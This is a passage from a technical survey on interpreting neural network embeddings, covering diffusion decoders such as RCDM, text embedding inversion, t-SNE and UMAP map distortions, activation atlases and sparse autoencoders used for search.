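Bordes and colleagues trained a sampling decoder, which they call a representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM), for DINO and several other encoders. During training, a diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to photographs in various amounts. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until a clean picture remains.

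RCDM also gives the network the embedding of the photograph it is restoring. One layer compresses the embedding from 2048 numbers to 512, which adjust the scaling of activations throughout the network. Training uses no labels and leaves the encoder frozen, but each encoder needs its own RCDM. After training on ImageNet, the model can generate any number of images from the embedding of a new photograph, each from different starting noise.

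As before, we treat features that stay the same across samples as encoded in the embedding, and features that vary as not encoded. The second inference is valid only if the samples really have the intended embedding, because an imprecise decoder would also produce variation. For example, IC-GAN, an earlier generator that also takes an embedding as input, is trained to match a neighbourhood of up to 50 similar photographs, so its samples vary more than RCDM's and their embeddings are farther from the original.

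The fidelity test for RCDM takes the embedding of a photograph from ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set, generates an image from it, and encodes that image again. It then ranks the validation photographs by how close their embeddings are to the new one. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/rank for the original photographs, so an original ranked first contributes 1 and one ranked fourth contributes 0.25.

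| Encoder | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Trained with labels | 5.65 | 0.69 |

The first four encoders were trained without labels, by methods that separate the embeddings of different photographs. An encoder trained with labels tends to give all the photographs of a class similar embeddings, so a small decoder error can make another photograph rank first. The rank therefore depends on how close together the embeddings are as well as on the decoder. Bordes and colleagues also measured distances directly for some examples, and found that the RCDM samples were closer to the target embedding than any photograph in the ImageNet training set.

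### What the projector discards

Encoders such as DINO have two parts during training. The *backbone*, here a ResNet50, produces the 2048 numbers, and a small network called the *projector* converts them into a second vector, with 256 numbers for DINO and 8192 for Barlow Twins. The training objective applies only to the projector's output. After training, users generally discard the projector and use the backbone's vector, because classifiers trained on that vector are more accurate.

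Bordes and colleagues trained separate RCDMs on the two vectors to find out why. Samples from backbone vectors closely resembled the original photograph, down to the pose and size of the animal. Samples from projector vectors varied far more, and some showed a different class of object. *Linear probes*, which are linear classifiers trained on frozen vectors, were also about ten percentage points less accurate on projector vectors than on backbone vectors across the encoders. A probe on the Barlow Twins backbone classified 72.6 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly.

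The projector's only input is the backbone's vector, so it can discard or rearrange information about the photograph but cannot add any. A linear probe cannot distinguish discarding from rearranging, because it can miss information that is present, and this one tested only class labels. The diffusion decoder's samples are better evidence that the projector discards detail, because the decoder can also use information that is encoded nonlinearly.

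In a second experiment, Bordes and colleagues shifted a photograph vertically, zoomed in and out, removed its colour or changed its colours, and sampled from the embedding of each version. The samples from backbone vectors reflected the size of the object, the colours of the background and whether the photograph had colour, but not the vertical shift. The samples from DINO's projector vectors still reflected size, but no longer the background colours or the loss of colour. Because training rewards invariance to such alterations, many researchers had assumed that the backbone is invariant to them too. The samples suggest that most of this invariance arises in the projector, though the difference between backbone and projector was small for Barlow Twins and mainly concerned colour.

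RCDM can also help to explain why an encoder fails. Bordes and colleagues trained one with cropping as the only data augmentation, without the usual colour changes. A linear probe on its embeddings reached 95 per cent accuracy on the training photographs but only about 20 per cent on new ones. Samples from the embedding of a guitar had the right colours but no guitar shape, so the encoder had apparently learned to tell photographs apart by colour and texture, which the accuracy figures alone would not have revealed.

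Their attempts to find meaningful parts within an embedding had less consistent results. They looked up a photograph's nearest neighbours, found the coordinates that were most often nonzero among them, set these to zero and decoded the result. For a dog wearing clothes, the samples showed various clothes without a dog or the original background. For another dog, the same operation removed the background and left the dog. The method therefore does not give each coordinate a fixed meaning, since what the removed coordinates represent depends on the photograph and its neighbours. Setting coordinates to zero may also create vectors that no photograph would produce, and RCDM was not trained on such vectors.

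### What a decoder can add or miss

Both halves of the reading rule can fail. A property may stay constant across samples because it is common in the decoder's training data, even if the embedding does not record it. Suppose again that an encoder records the spaniel but not the background, and that 95 per cent of the spaniels in the decoder's training data stand on grass. An ideal sampling decoder then puts grass in 95 per cent of its samples. The probability that seven samples all show grass is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent, so a researcher who looks at seven samples will probably conclude that the embedding records grass.

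As before, encoding the samples again does not expose this error. A better check is to change the property in the input. If the researcher embeds a photograph of a spaniel on a beach and the samples still show grass, the grass comes from the decoder. The experiment with zooms and colours works this way. Unusual inputs can also provide a check. Bordes and colleagues gave the embeddings of microscope images, sketches and a satellite picture of the Earth to an RCDM trained on ImageNet, and the samples shared some characteristics with each. These images differ so much from the training photographs that the resemblance must come largely from the embedding.

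Comparisons between encoders are safer than conclusions about a single one. If two RCDMs were trained on the same photographs, a systematic difference between their samples is unlikely to come from the training data. Bordes and colleagues included a ResNet50 with random weights as a baseline. They also checked whether RCDM was copying by looking up the training photographs most similar to its samples, and found that the samples were new images. RCDM could still have added details typical of its training photographs, such as the grass.

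The opposite error occurs when the embedding contains a property but the decoder fails to use it. Bordes and colleagues found an example with segmentation masks from the Cityscapes street-scene dataset, which mark the road, cars and buildings in flat colours. An RCDM trained on ImageNet reconstructed these masks poorly from DINO embeddings. A new RCDM trained on Cityscapes masks, with the encoder unchanged, produced reconstructions that almost matched the originals, which showed that the embeddings already contained the information.

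Variation across samples is therefore weaker evidence than it seems when the inputs differ from the decoder's training data. Bordes and colleagues recommend training or fine-tuning the decoder on the kind of image under study. A decoder that produces only masks needs less information to reconstruct one, but its training data doesn't determine which mask to draw, so most of the match between input and reconstruction has to come from the embedding. If the question concerns a single property, such as the presence of a collar, training a classifier to predict it from the embedding is an easier check.

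### Recovering text

Researchers have mostly developed text embedding inversion as an attack. A company may store embeddings of private documents, assuming that nobody can read them. Shu summarises the early attacks as partly recovering the words of a sentence from its embedding. Later systems work in a loop: a language model proposes a text, the encoder embeds it, and the model revises the text using the difference between its embedding and the target. The best-known system of this kind is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. Comparing the embeddings after every proposal also checks the reconstruction's fidelity.

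Shu objects that the recovered text depends on the decoder and its training data as well as on the embedding, the same problem as with the spaniel on grass. With text, it is easier to judge how serious this problem is. A language model can predict "you" after "thank", so recovering that word is weak evidence that the embedding contained it. But if an account number or an unfamiliar surname comes out correctly, the embedding must have contained it, because the model could not have predicted it. An overall percentage of recovered words counts both kinds together.

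More recent work also recovers text without a trained decoder, but from a network's internal layers rather than from finished sentence or document embeddings.

### Defining a representation by what can be recovered

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, use input recovery to define what a vector represents. Under their definition, a vector h represents x whenever a chosen recovery procedure π gives π(h) = x, whatever input produced h. The usual view is that a vector represents the input that caused it. Their π is an optimisation that searches for the input whose features best match h. If π were the Hypersolid search, the boat's vector would represent a boat with a red funnel. They would call this a *misrepresentation*, because the recovered content differs from the true input.

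Many vectors may lead back to the same input, and Onoo and colleagues measure how far these extend. The *representation size* of x is

r(x) = the largest distance between h and f(x) among all h from which π recovers x

They added random noise of ten strengths to the features of 64 ImageNet photographs and tried to recover each photograph. They measured distance as 1 minus the correlation and counted a recovery as successful if it was within 0.1 of the original pixels. In the lower layers of VGG19, an older image classifier, recovery still succeeded when the noise had moved the features a distance of 0.7. The lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP showed a similar pattern.

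For text, they optimised token probabilities and allowed up to 30 per cent of the recovered tokens to be wrong. Recovery from lower layers was nearly perfect for BERT and OPT-350m, a small language model, even at distances of up to 0.7. GPT-2 did much worse, but its results were still well above chance.

They attribute this robustness to redundancy. In a simple model, 100 artificial neurons respond to a single number, each most strongly to a different value. That number determines all 100 responses, so they can form only a narrow range of patterns. Random noise mostly moves the responses away from every possible pattern, so the closest possible pattern is often still the original.

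This explanation also suggests why the result may not apply to embeddings. The early layers of VGG19 hold more numbers than the image, whereas an embedding holds far fewer. Onoo and colleagues also found that the link between dimension and representation size weakened in higher layers. Their measure has other limits. Photographs that VGG19 classified correctly had larger representation sizes than misclassified ones, but the comparison used only eight of each. Random noise images had a representation size of zero in every layer, which may partly reflect a regulariser that discourages noise in reconstructions. Tolerance of random noise also does not imply tolerance of a small, deliberately chosen change.

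The definition makes explicit that what a vector represents depends on the procedure used to decode it. With the Cityscapes masks, the same DINO embedding represents the mask under one decoder and something vaguer under another.

### Using the original input

Searching for matching inputs ignores the computation that produced the vector, although a researcher who wants to explain a network usually has the original input. Shu's method instead uses that input and works backwards from a chosen feature, layer by layer, through the computation the network performed on it.

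Ordinary backpropagation follows the same route, but it carries sensitivities rather than activations. Consider a layer that doubles its input and turns 3 into 6. Backpropagation multiplies by the same factor again on the way back and turns 6 into 12, while a true inverse would return 3. Shu therefore adds a correction G, which he fits by regression on a set of calibration inputs:

G = S_HR (S_RR + λI)⁻¹

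S_HR measures how the true activations vary with the backpropagated values, S_RR measures how the backpropagated values vary among themselves, and λ stabilises the calculation. With a single true activation of 3, a backpropagated value of 12 and λ = 0, G = (3 × 12) / 12² = 0.25, and multiplying the backpropagated value by G recovers the true activation, 0.25 × 12 = 3.

In a real network the factor changes from input to input, so a fixed G leaves errors. If the estimate is 2.5 instead of 3, the method passes 2.5 forward through the doubling layer and gets 5 instead of 6. It sends the missing 1 back as 2, and a second fitted correction turns this into the missing 0.5. After calibration, the same corrections work for new inputs without a search for each one. Shu applies them to convolutional networks, vision transformers and GPT-2. For GPT-2, the result is a vector for each token of the original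 text, showing how strongly each position contributes to the chosen feature.

The corrections have no constant term, so a feature with value zero produces an empty picture, and the method cannot insert a standard image of its own. However, the backward steps depend on which units the original input activated, and that pattern itself contains information about the input. In Shu's control experiments, combining a feature with the backward steps of a different input changed the picture. The picture therefore depends on both the feature and the input, as Shu acknowledges, so it can't show what the vector alone contains. The method also doesn't work for an embedding whose original input is missing.

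Shu tested whether the pictured features matter to the network by intervening on them directly. Intervening on groups of features that the method picked as supporting a prediction reduced the network's margin for that prediction more than intervening on random groups did, in all 48 combinations of model, layer and group size. This evidence about the features does not depend on whether their pictures are accurate.

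### Small changes that move an embedding

*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) uses inversion to study the shape of an embedding space rather than to reconstruct inputs. Asperti embedded human-made and AI-generated paintings with CLIP and computed the two main axes along which the embeddings vary. The two groups largely separated along these axes, even though the calculation did not use their labels. He wanted to know what the axes represent.

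A painting's coordinate on axis i is pᵢ(x) = (f(x) − μ) · vᵢ, where μ is the average embedding and vᵢ is the direction of the axis. Starting from a painting x₀, Asperti searched for a change δ that moves this coordinate up or down:

x = x₀ + δ, with δ = ε tanh(u)

The search adjusts u freely, but no pixel value changes by more than ε because tanh lies between −1 and 1. A total variation penalty keeps the change smooth.

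In four examples, changes of less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 moved the paintings by 0.21 to 0.40 along the first axis, in one case from 0.03 to 0.43, yet the altered paintings looked almost identical to the originals. These examples are not typical, as the average movement across a whole collection of generated paintings, reported in a later summary, was 0.079. Visible changes can have little effect by comparison. Removing all the colour left a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the original embedding, and the two groups remained largely separate.

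Images with the same embedding can look different, and Asperti's examples show that images that look the same can have noticeably different embeddings. A reconstruction that resembles the original may therefore still fail a fidelity check. Asperti notes that adversarial examples exploit the same sensitivity. He adds that changes that leave an image looking the same can move it along the main axes of a whole collection. He tested only CLIP, and only on paintings.

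Asperti also used inversion to test explanations of the first axis. One candidate was a set of texture statistics that describe edges and contrasts at several scales. A small network given these statistics could predict about 60 per cent of the variation along the axis. But when he altered paintings to change the network's prediction and then embedded them with CLIP, their embeddings moved only about a quarter as far as under direct optimisation. The statistics account for part of what CLIP responds to, but a good prediction score alone would have made the explanation look more complete than it is.

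## Maps and nearest neighbours

Researchers have long used two simpler tools to get an overview of a whole collection of embeddings, rather than a single direction or vector. One lists the items nearest to a given item, and the other draws a map with every item as a point. Both need only the embeddings, so they work even when the encoder is unavailable.

A program lists nearest neighbours by comparing the chosen embedding with every other one, using distance or cosine similarity, and printing the closest ten. It works in the full space, which avoids any distortion. However, it prints ten items even if the collection contains nothing similar, so the user has to look at the distances as well as the names. The list also doesn't show why two items are close. The two Led Zeppelin songs may be close because they share a band, a decade or an audience.

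### The Embedding Projector and later viewers

Smilkov and colleagues interviewed engineers and researchers at Google about their work with embeddings before presenting the Embedding Projector, a web application, in 2016. The interviewees wanted to inspect a point's neighbours, see large clusters and the overall shape of the data, and find meaningful directions.

The user uploads a table of embeddings with labels and gets a map in two or three dimensions. Clicking on a point highlights its nearest neighbours and lists them with their distances. The user can also isolate a cluster and compute a new map from its points alone, which sometimes helps more than zooming in.

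To examine a direction, the user types two search terms. The program averages the embeddings whose labels match each term and takes the difference:

axis = mean of embeddings matching term A − mean of embeddings matching term B

This is the "woman" minus "man" calculation with groups instead of single words. On a set of short email replies, such an axis showed a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in a full stop and phrases ending in an exclamation mark.

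Later viewers handle more points and offer more ways to interact with them. In their review of mapping methods, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) mention DeepScatter, which runs in a browser and loads data on demand, and ManiVault, a framework for building specialised viewers. They also used a language model to name the clusters that an algorithm found on a map of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. These clusters may not exist in the original 768 dimensions, and de Bodt and colleagues warn against using them for further analysis.

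### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP place the points

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction v₁ along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction v₂ that varies most among those perpendicular to v₁. If μ is the average embedding, an item x goes to the position

((x − μ) · v₁, (x − μ) · v₂)

PCA preserves as much of the total variance as any flat projection can. It never increases distances, so two points are at least as far apart in the full space as they are on the map. Points that overlap on the map may still be far apart in the full space, because they can differ along the directions that PCA left out. For the Wikipedia paragraphs, the first two directions accounted for only 6.6 per cent of the variance, and the map showed no clear structure.

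*t-SNE*, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, gives up on preserving distances in general and concentrates on neighbours. For each pair of embeddings, it computes how likely j is to be a neighbour of i:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points k other than i. The width σᵢ depends on a setting called *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of close neighbours that each point should have. In a crowded region the algorithm picks a small σᵢ, and in a sparse region a large one. It then averages the two values for each pair and divides by the number of points n, which gives

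pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

On the map, where the points have positions y, the corresponding quantity is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs. t-SNE moves the points by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Each term carries the weight pᵢⱼ, so the result depends mostly on whether close neighbours stay close.

*UMAP* (2018) links each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph and optimises a layout to have a similar graph, using cross-entropy to measure the difference. De Bodt and colleagues compare UMAP and t-SNE to a physical system in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, which produces tighter clusters. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, both methods produced clusters that matched topics such as mathematics and video games. UMAP separated the large topics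 more clearly, while t-SNE revealed smaller ones, such as individual countries.

### Why a flat map has to distort

The four corners of a regular tetrahedron with edges of length 1 are all at distance 1 from each other. No flat map can reproduce this, because at most three points in a plane can all be equally far apart. If we draw the four points as a unit square, the sides have the correct length, but the two diagonals become 1.41. If we draw a triangle with sides of length 1 and put the fourth point in the middle, three distances shrink to 0.58. A reader could wrongly conclude from the square that some pairs are less similar than others, or from the triangle that one item is typical of the rest.

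A 2048-dimensional space can hold up to 2049 points that are all the same distance from one another. Distances between high-dimensional embeddings tend to be similar, so the problem isn't limited to contrived examples.

Preserving only which items are neighbours can also be impossible. Suppose two items count as neighbours if they are at most 1 apart, and one item has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. If a flat map keeps all six within distance 1 of that item, at least two of them must be separated by an angle of 60 degrees or less around it, which puts them at most 1 apart. The map must therefore either separate a real pair of neighbours or create a false one. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, prove that in many cases no space of fixed low dimension can keep neighbours close and non-neighbours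 apart, even if all other distances are free to change.

### Sizes, gaps and clumps

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson ran t-SNE on artificial data whose structure they knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map. This happens because t-SNE adjusts the width σᵢ for each point, which evens out dense and sparse regions.

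Gaps between clusters were also unreliable. In a test with three clusters of 50 points each, where one pair was five times as far apart as another, a perplexity of 50 showed the spacing roughly correctly, but lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tested showed the spacing correctly. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret these gaps as real distances despite such warnings.

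A map can also show clusters when the data is pure noise. Wattenberg and colleagues sampled 500 random points in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map showed distinct clumps, while at a perplexity of 30 the points were spread almost evenly. Someone who tried both settings and kept the more structured map would therefore choose the wrong one.

### Strong clusters from weak ones

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that even when clusters do exist, a t-SNE map cannot reveal how well separated they are. The proof uses the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. In the formula for p(j|i), adding C multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels.

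For example, suppose that items in the same group are at distance 1 and items in different groups at distance 3. The *silhouette score*, a standard measure of separation, compares an item's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

(b − a) / max(a, b) = (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67

Adding 99 to each squared distance changes 1 and 9 to 100 and 108. The distances are now 10 and 10.39, and the score falls to 0.04. The groups have almost merged, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps as before. A nearest-neighbour list would also contain the same names in the same order, though its distances would show the change.

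Conversely, tiny differences in the data can produce very different maps. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1 per cent. Different changes produced strikingly different maps. UMAP was similarly unstable in their preliminary tests.

They also proved that t-SNE cannot show extreme outliers. The values p(j|i) for a point i add up to 1 however remote the point is, so the point always attracts some neighbours on the map. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent transactions with the rest, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones separate.

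One of their experiments used embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 artificial points, designed to become neighbours of many articles at once, halved the silhouette score of the topics on the map. Adding 1,100 distant outliers kept the topics distinct, because t-SNE absorbed the outliers into the existing clusters. The 220 points were a deliberate attack, so the experiment doesn't show how often such damage occurs in practice.

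### How much survives in real data

The most detailed measurements come from biology, where researchers map cells by the activity of their genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on t-SNE and UMAP maps with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average dissimilarity was above 0.7, where 1 means no overlap. This corresponds to at most about 14 shared neighbours. Rankings of which cell types are closest to each other correlated with the original rankings at 0.4 at most. Among cells that were equidistant in the original data, the largest distance on the maps was 4 to 200 times the smallest, compared with 1.41 times for the corners of a unit square. Chari and Pachter concluded that such maps are counterproductive even for exploration.

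They also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, and by two measures this arrangement preserved distances about as well as t-SNE or UMAP. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that result but objected that neither method is designed to preserve distances. They instead measured how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map are of the same type as the cell. The figure was above 90 per cent for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62 per cent for PCA and the elephant. Every method preserved fewer than 40 per cent of a cell's exact neighbours.

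The two sets of numbers are compatible because a map can replace most of a cell's neighbours with other cells of the same type, which leaves the groups intact. The cell types came from clustering the same data, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, but Lause and colleagues got the same result on simulated data with known types.

They also found that the types had a much higher silhouette score on the maps than in the original data, which they attribute to the poor quality of high-dimensional distances. The proof by Bergam and colleagues suggests another possible explanation, that the groups are real but the map exaggerates the space between them. It is uncertain how far the percentages apply to neural network embeddings, though the Wikipedia map also has groups that make sense.

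### Activation atlases

A dot on a map has no content until someone looks up the item behind it. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, replaced the dots with synthesised images. They worked with InceptionV1, an image classifier whose inner layers produce a separate vector for each patch of a photograph. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run one million photographs through the network and record the vector of one randomly chosen patch from each.
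2. Project the million vectors to two dimensions with UMAP or t-SNE.
3. Lay a grid over the map.
4. Average the original high-dimensional vectors that fall within each cell.
5. Synthesise an image for each average and place it in its cell.

For the last step they used a compromise between the dot product and cosine similarity. If h is the vector that the image produces and v is the average, they maximised

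(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

which is the dot product multiplied by the cosine n times. With n = 1 and v = (1, 0), the earlier embeddings (3, 4) and (2, 0) score 1.8 and 2, so the one without unrelated content wins.

The resulting atlas of a middle layer has regions of animal heads, fur, legs, ground, water, fruit and text. Carter and colleagues also estimated which classes each cell supports. An atlas for "great white shark" contained a cell that resembled both a shark's teeth and the stitching on a baseball. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and about two in five photographs switched to the intended class. This is evidence that an atlas can help predict the network's behaviour, although they selected the examples, tested only one network, and note that some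 patches suggested by atlas pictures have no effect.

The projection settings and the grid size can change how an atlas looks, and its synthesised images depend on the regulariser. If a cell holds two different kinds of vector, their average may match neither, and the image may show a blend that the network never represents. Clustering the vectors in the full space would keep the averages closer to real activations, but Carter and colleagues tried this and found the pictures less interpretable, so they preferred the grid.

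They also traced paths across the atlas, and along one path the number and size of fruits seemed to change. They caution that a path that looks smooth on the atlas may not be smooth in the full space. Atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare, because similar features appear in unrelated places.

### From a cluster on a map to a claim about the embedding

If a map of customer reviews shows a separate cluster of complaints about late delivery, the encoder may group such complaints. The analyst can check this by measuring whether these complaints are closer to each other than to other reviews in the full embeddings. Reviews that were not on the map make a better test, because anyone who looks at enough maps will find a cluster somewhere. De Bodt and colleagues recommend testing every hypothesis independently of the map.

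Rerunning the projection is only a partial check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that on some data sets the clusters change from run to run, while on others the map is extremely stable even though it is fitting noise. It proposes showing users the variation across many runs. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* offers a software package that displays on the map how distances are distorted.

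None of these checks shows what a direction in the embedding means. t-SNE and UMAP use only the distances between embeddings. Rotating the embeddings doesn't change these distances under the usual measures, so the axes of the map don't correspond to any particular direction. PCA's axes are real directions in the embedding, but PCA chooses them for their variance, and one axis can combine several properties that vary together. The Embedding Projector's custom axes start out with a meaning only because the user defines them with search terms.

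## Splitting embeddings into sparse features and putting them to use

Maps and neighbour lists show which items an encoder places close together, but not which properties put them there. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help because it rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Turning those directions into something readable usually takes five steps:

1. Collect the embeddings of a large number of documents or images.
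2. Train an SAE to rebuild each embedding from a few features.
3. For each feature, find its exemplars, along with some inputs that do not activate it.
4. Have a person or a language model name what the exemplars share and the other inputs lack.
5. Test the name by using it to predict which new inputs activate the feature.

The last step is needed because exemplars often fit more than one name, just as Jensen's strawberry pictures could have stood for a single strawberry, a large one or a whole one.

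Here is an example with invented numbers and only four entries per embedding. An astronomy abstract disputes a claim about planets around red dwarf stars, and its embedding is (0.8, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5). The SAE activates three features:

| Feature | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exoplanets | 1.0 | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) |
| Red dwarf stars | 0.5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0) |
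| Refutation of a theory | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4) |

The contributions add up to (0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4). A reader can describe the abstract as mainly about exoplanets, partly about red dwarfs, and critical of a theory. No labelled feature accounts for the remainder, (0, 0, −0.1, 0.1). Real SAEs also leave a remainder, which may contain important information.

### Steering a search through scientific abstracts

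O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, were among the first to apply this method to text embeddings. They embedded about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts with a commercial OpenAI model, and trained separate SAEs for the two fields. Each SAE had between 3,072 and 12,288 features, of which 16 to 128 could be active for each abstract. GPT-4o named the features, and a smaller model tested each name on six abstracts, three of which activated the feature.

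Some features stood for topics, such as the cosmic microwave background. Others stood for a method (finding periodicity in data) or an attitude (criticising or refuting a theory).

With 16 active features and the smallest dictionary, the squared reconstruction error was about 23 per cent of the error from always guessing the average embedding. With 128 active features and the largest dictionary, it was about 9 per cent. But the features' names did better in the tests when the dictionary was small and few features were active, so a researcher has to balance accurate reconstruction against recognisable features. O'Neill and colleagues think the names did better because smaller, sparser SAEs learn broader features, which are easier to identify.

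The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear. O'Neill and colleagues matched features across SAEs of different sizes by the cosine similarity of their directions. Some features recurred almost unchanged, while others split into narrower topics in the larger SAE. This *feature splitting* makes it doubtful that an embedding has one correct set of features.

They also looked for *feature families* within a single SAE, in which a broad parent feature accompanies several narrower ones. For each pair of features, they computed

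(number of abstracts with both i and j) / (number of abstracts with i)

and ignored values below 0.1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "transformer models" is active on 1,000 abstracts, "vision transformers" on 100, and both on 80. The ratio is 0.8 starting from the narrow feature and 0.08 starting from the broad one. The method keeps the strongest links that form no loops, and points each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one. It then removes the parents and repeats the process to find smaller families.

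In astronomy, parent features appeared together with their child features about 7 to 12 times as often as the child features appeared with each other. In computer science the ratio was 1.2 to 3.5, so the hierarchy was much weaker. The method also assumes that more frequent features are more general, which may not be true.

The practical use was a search engine with sliders. A user types a query, sees which features it activates, and raises or lowers them. Because an SAE's decoder is linear, changing a feature's strength from z to z′ only requires adding a multiple of its direction d to the query's embedding:

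e′ = e + (z′ − z) d

If we treat the invented abstract as a query and remove the "refutation of a theory" feature, its embedding becomes (0.8, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1). Removing the feature also lowers the score on the red dwarf direction from 1.02 to 0.78, because the two directions overlap. O'Neill and colleagues therefore also explored a version that repeatedly adjusts the features until the new embedding has roughly the requested activations.

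To test steering, they took 50 real queries from each field and switched one active feature off and an unrelated one on. A language model compared the top ten results before and after, and picked the changed features from a list of five names. For comparison, another language model rewrote the query to make the same change. When the altered query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, the first model was about 20 per cent more accurate with steering than with rewriting. Steering whole families of features beat rewriting only when the aim was to suppress a topic.

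This experiment tests the names as well as the directions, since the judge had to match a change in the results to a name. But O'Neill and colleagues used only features whose names had scored above 0.9 in the earlier tests, so the result may not hold for a typical feature. The experiment also doesn't show whether people would find the papers they need more easily.

### How much a search engine loses

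Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, measured how much discarding an SAE's remainder hurts search performance. They used SimLM, an encoder that represents queries and passages as vectors of 768 numbers, and trained SAEs with 24,576 features each on about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO, a standard search collection. They then searched with the rebuilt embeddings instead of the originals.

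The mean reciprocal rank over the first ten results fell from 0.411 to 0.328 with about 32 active features per embedding, and to 0.371 with 128. The order of the full result lists still correlated with the original order at 0.93 to 0.96. Correlation over a long list can stay high even when the top results, which are the ones people read, change.

Park and colleagues also used the features to explain a failed search. For a query about which pathogen depends on living cells, SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses above the correct one, which explained that viruses need a living host. The query and the wrong passage shared a feature named after the immune system, whereas the correct passage activated a feature about viruses and host cells that the query did not. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The correct passage also activated the query's strongest feature, for pathogens,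 more strongly than the wrong passage did, so the feature names alone do not explain why it ranked lower.

### Searching by features instead of words

Traditional search engines keep an *inverted index*, which lists the documents containing each word. This is fast, but a search for "womb" misses a passage that uses only "uterus". Park and colleagues built such an index with sparse features in place of words, so the search and the passage can match through a shared feature for the anatomy of the uterus.

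Their more accurate version had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.368, compared with 0.411 for SimLM and 0.183 for BM25, the usual word-based ranking method. Its index was 1.27 gigabytes, compared with 26 for SimLM. On 988 queries for which BM25 did not rank the right passage in the top thousand, their version scored 0.143 and SimLM scored 0.185. Feature search thus keeps much, but not all, of the encoder's ability to match different wordings.

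Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, got better results by applying the SAE earlier. An encoder for text first computes a vector for every token and then usually pools these into one embedding. Clavié and colleagues trained their SAE on the token vectors, using ordinary web text rather than search data. For each document they add up a feature's activations over all tokens and take the square root, which gives a strength w. They then rank documents with BM25:

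score(q, d) = Σ IDF(j) · w_j(q) · w_j(d)(k₁ + 1) / (w_j(d) + k₁K_d)

The sum runs over the features j that query q and document d share. K_d is larger for long documents, and k₁ controls how quickly extra strength stops raising the score. The factor IDF(j) rewards rare features:

IDF(j) = log[(N − n_j + 0.5) / (n_j + 0.5)]

where n_j of the N documents contain feature j. In a collection of a million documents, a feature found in 100 of them gets a factor of about 9.2, and one found in 100,000 gets 2.2.

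BM25 suits these features because their frequencies roughly follow the pattern of words in natural language, with a few very common ones and many rare ones. Clavié and colleagues tested three encoders on 15 collections. The table gives the average nDCG, a measure of ranking quality that is highest when the most relevant documents come first:

| Encoder | Usual scoring | Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|
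| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. The same procedure on BERT, which was not trained for search, scored only 0.245, so the useful features seem to come from the encoder's search training. The gain for Nomic is tiny and may come partly from tuning BM25's settings on each collection, although Clavié and colleagues report that the method is robust to them. GTE-ModernColBERT got worse, probably because it already compares token vectors individually.

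The largest gain came on LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the weaknesses of single-vector search. The share of relevant documents that Contriever found in its first 20 results rose from 2.7 to 51 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for BM25, a word-based method.

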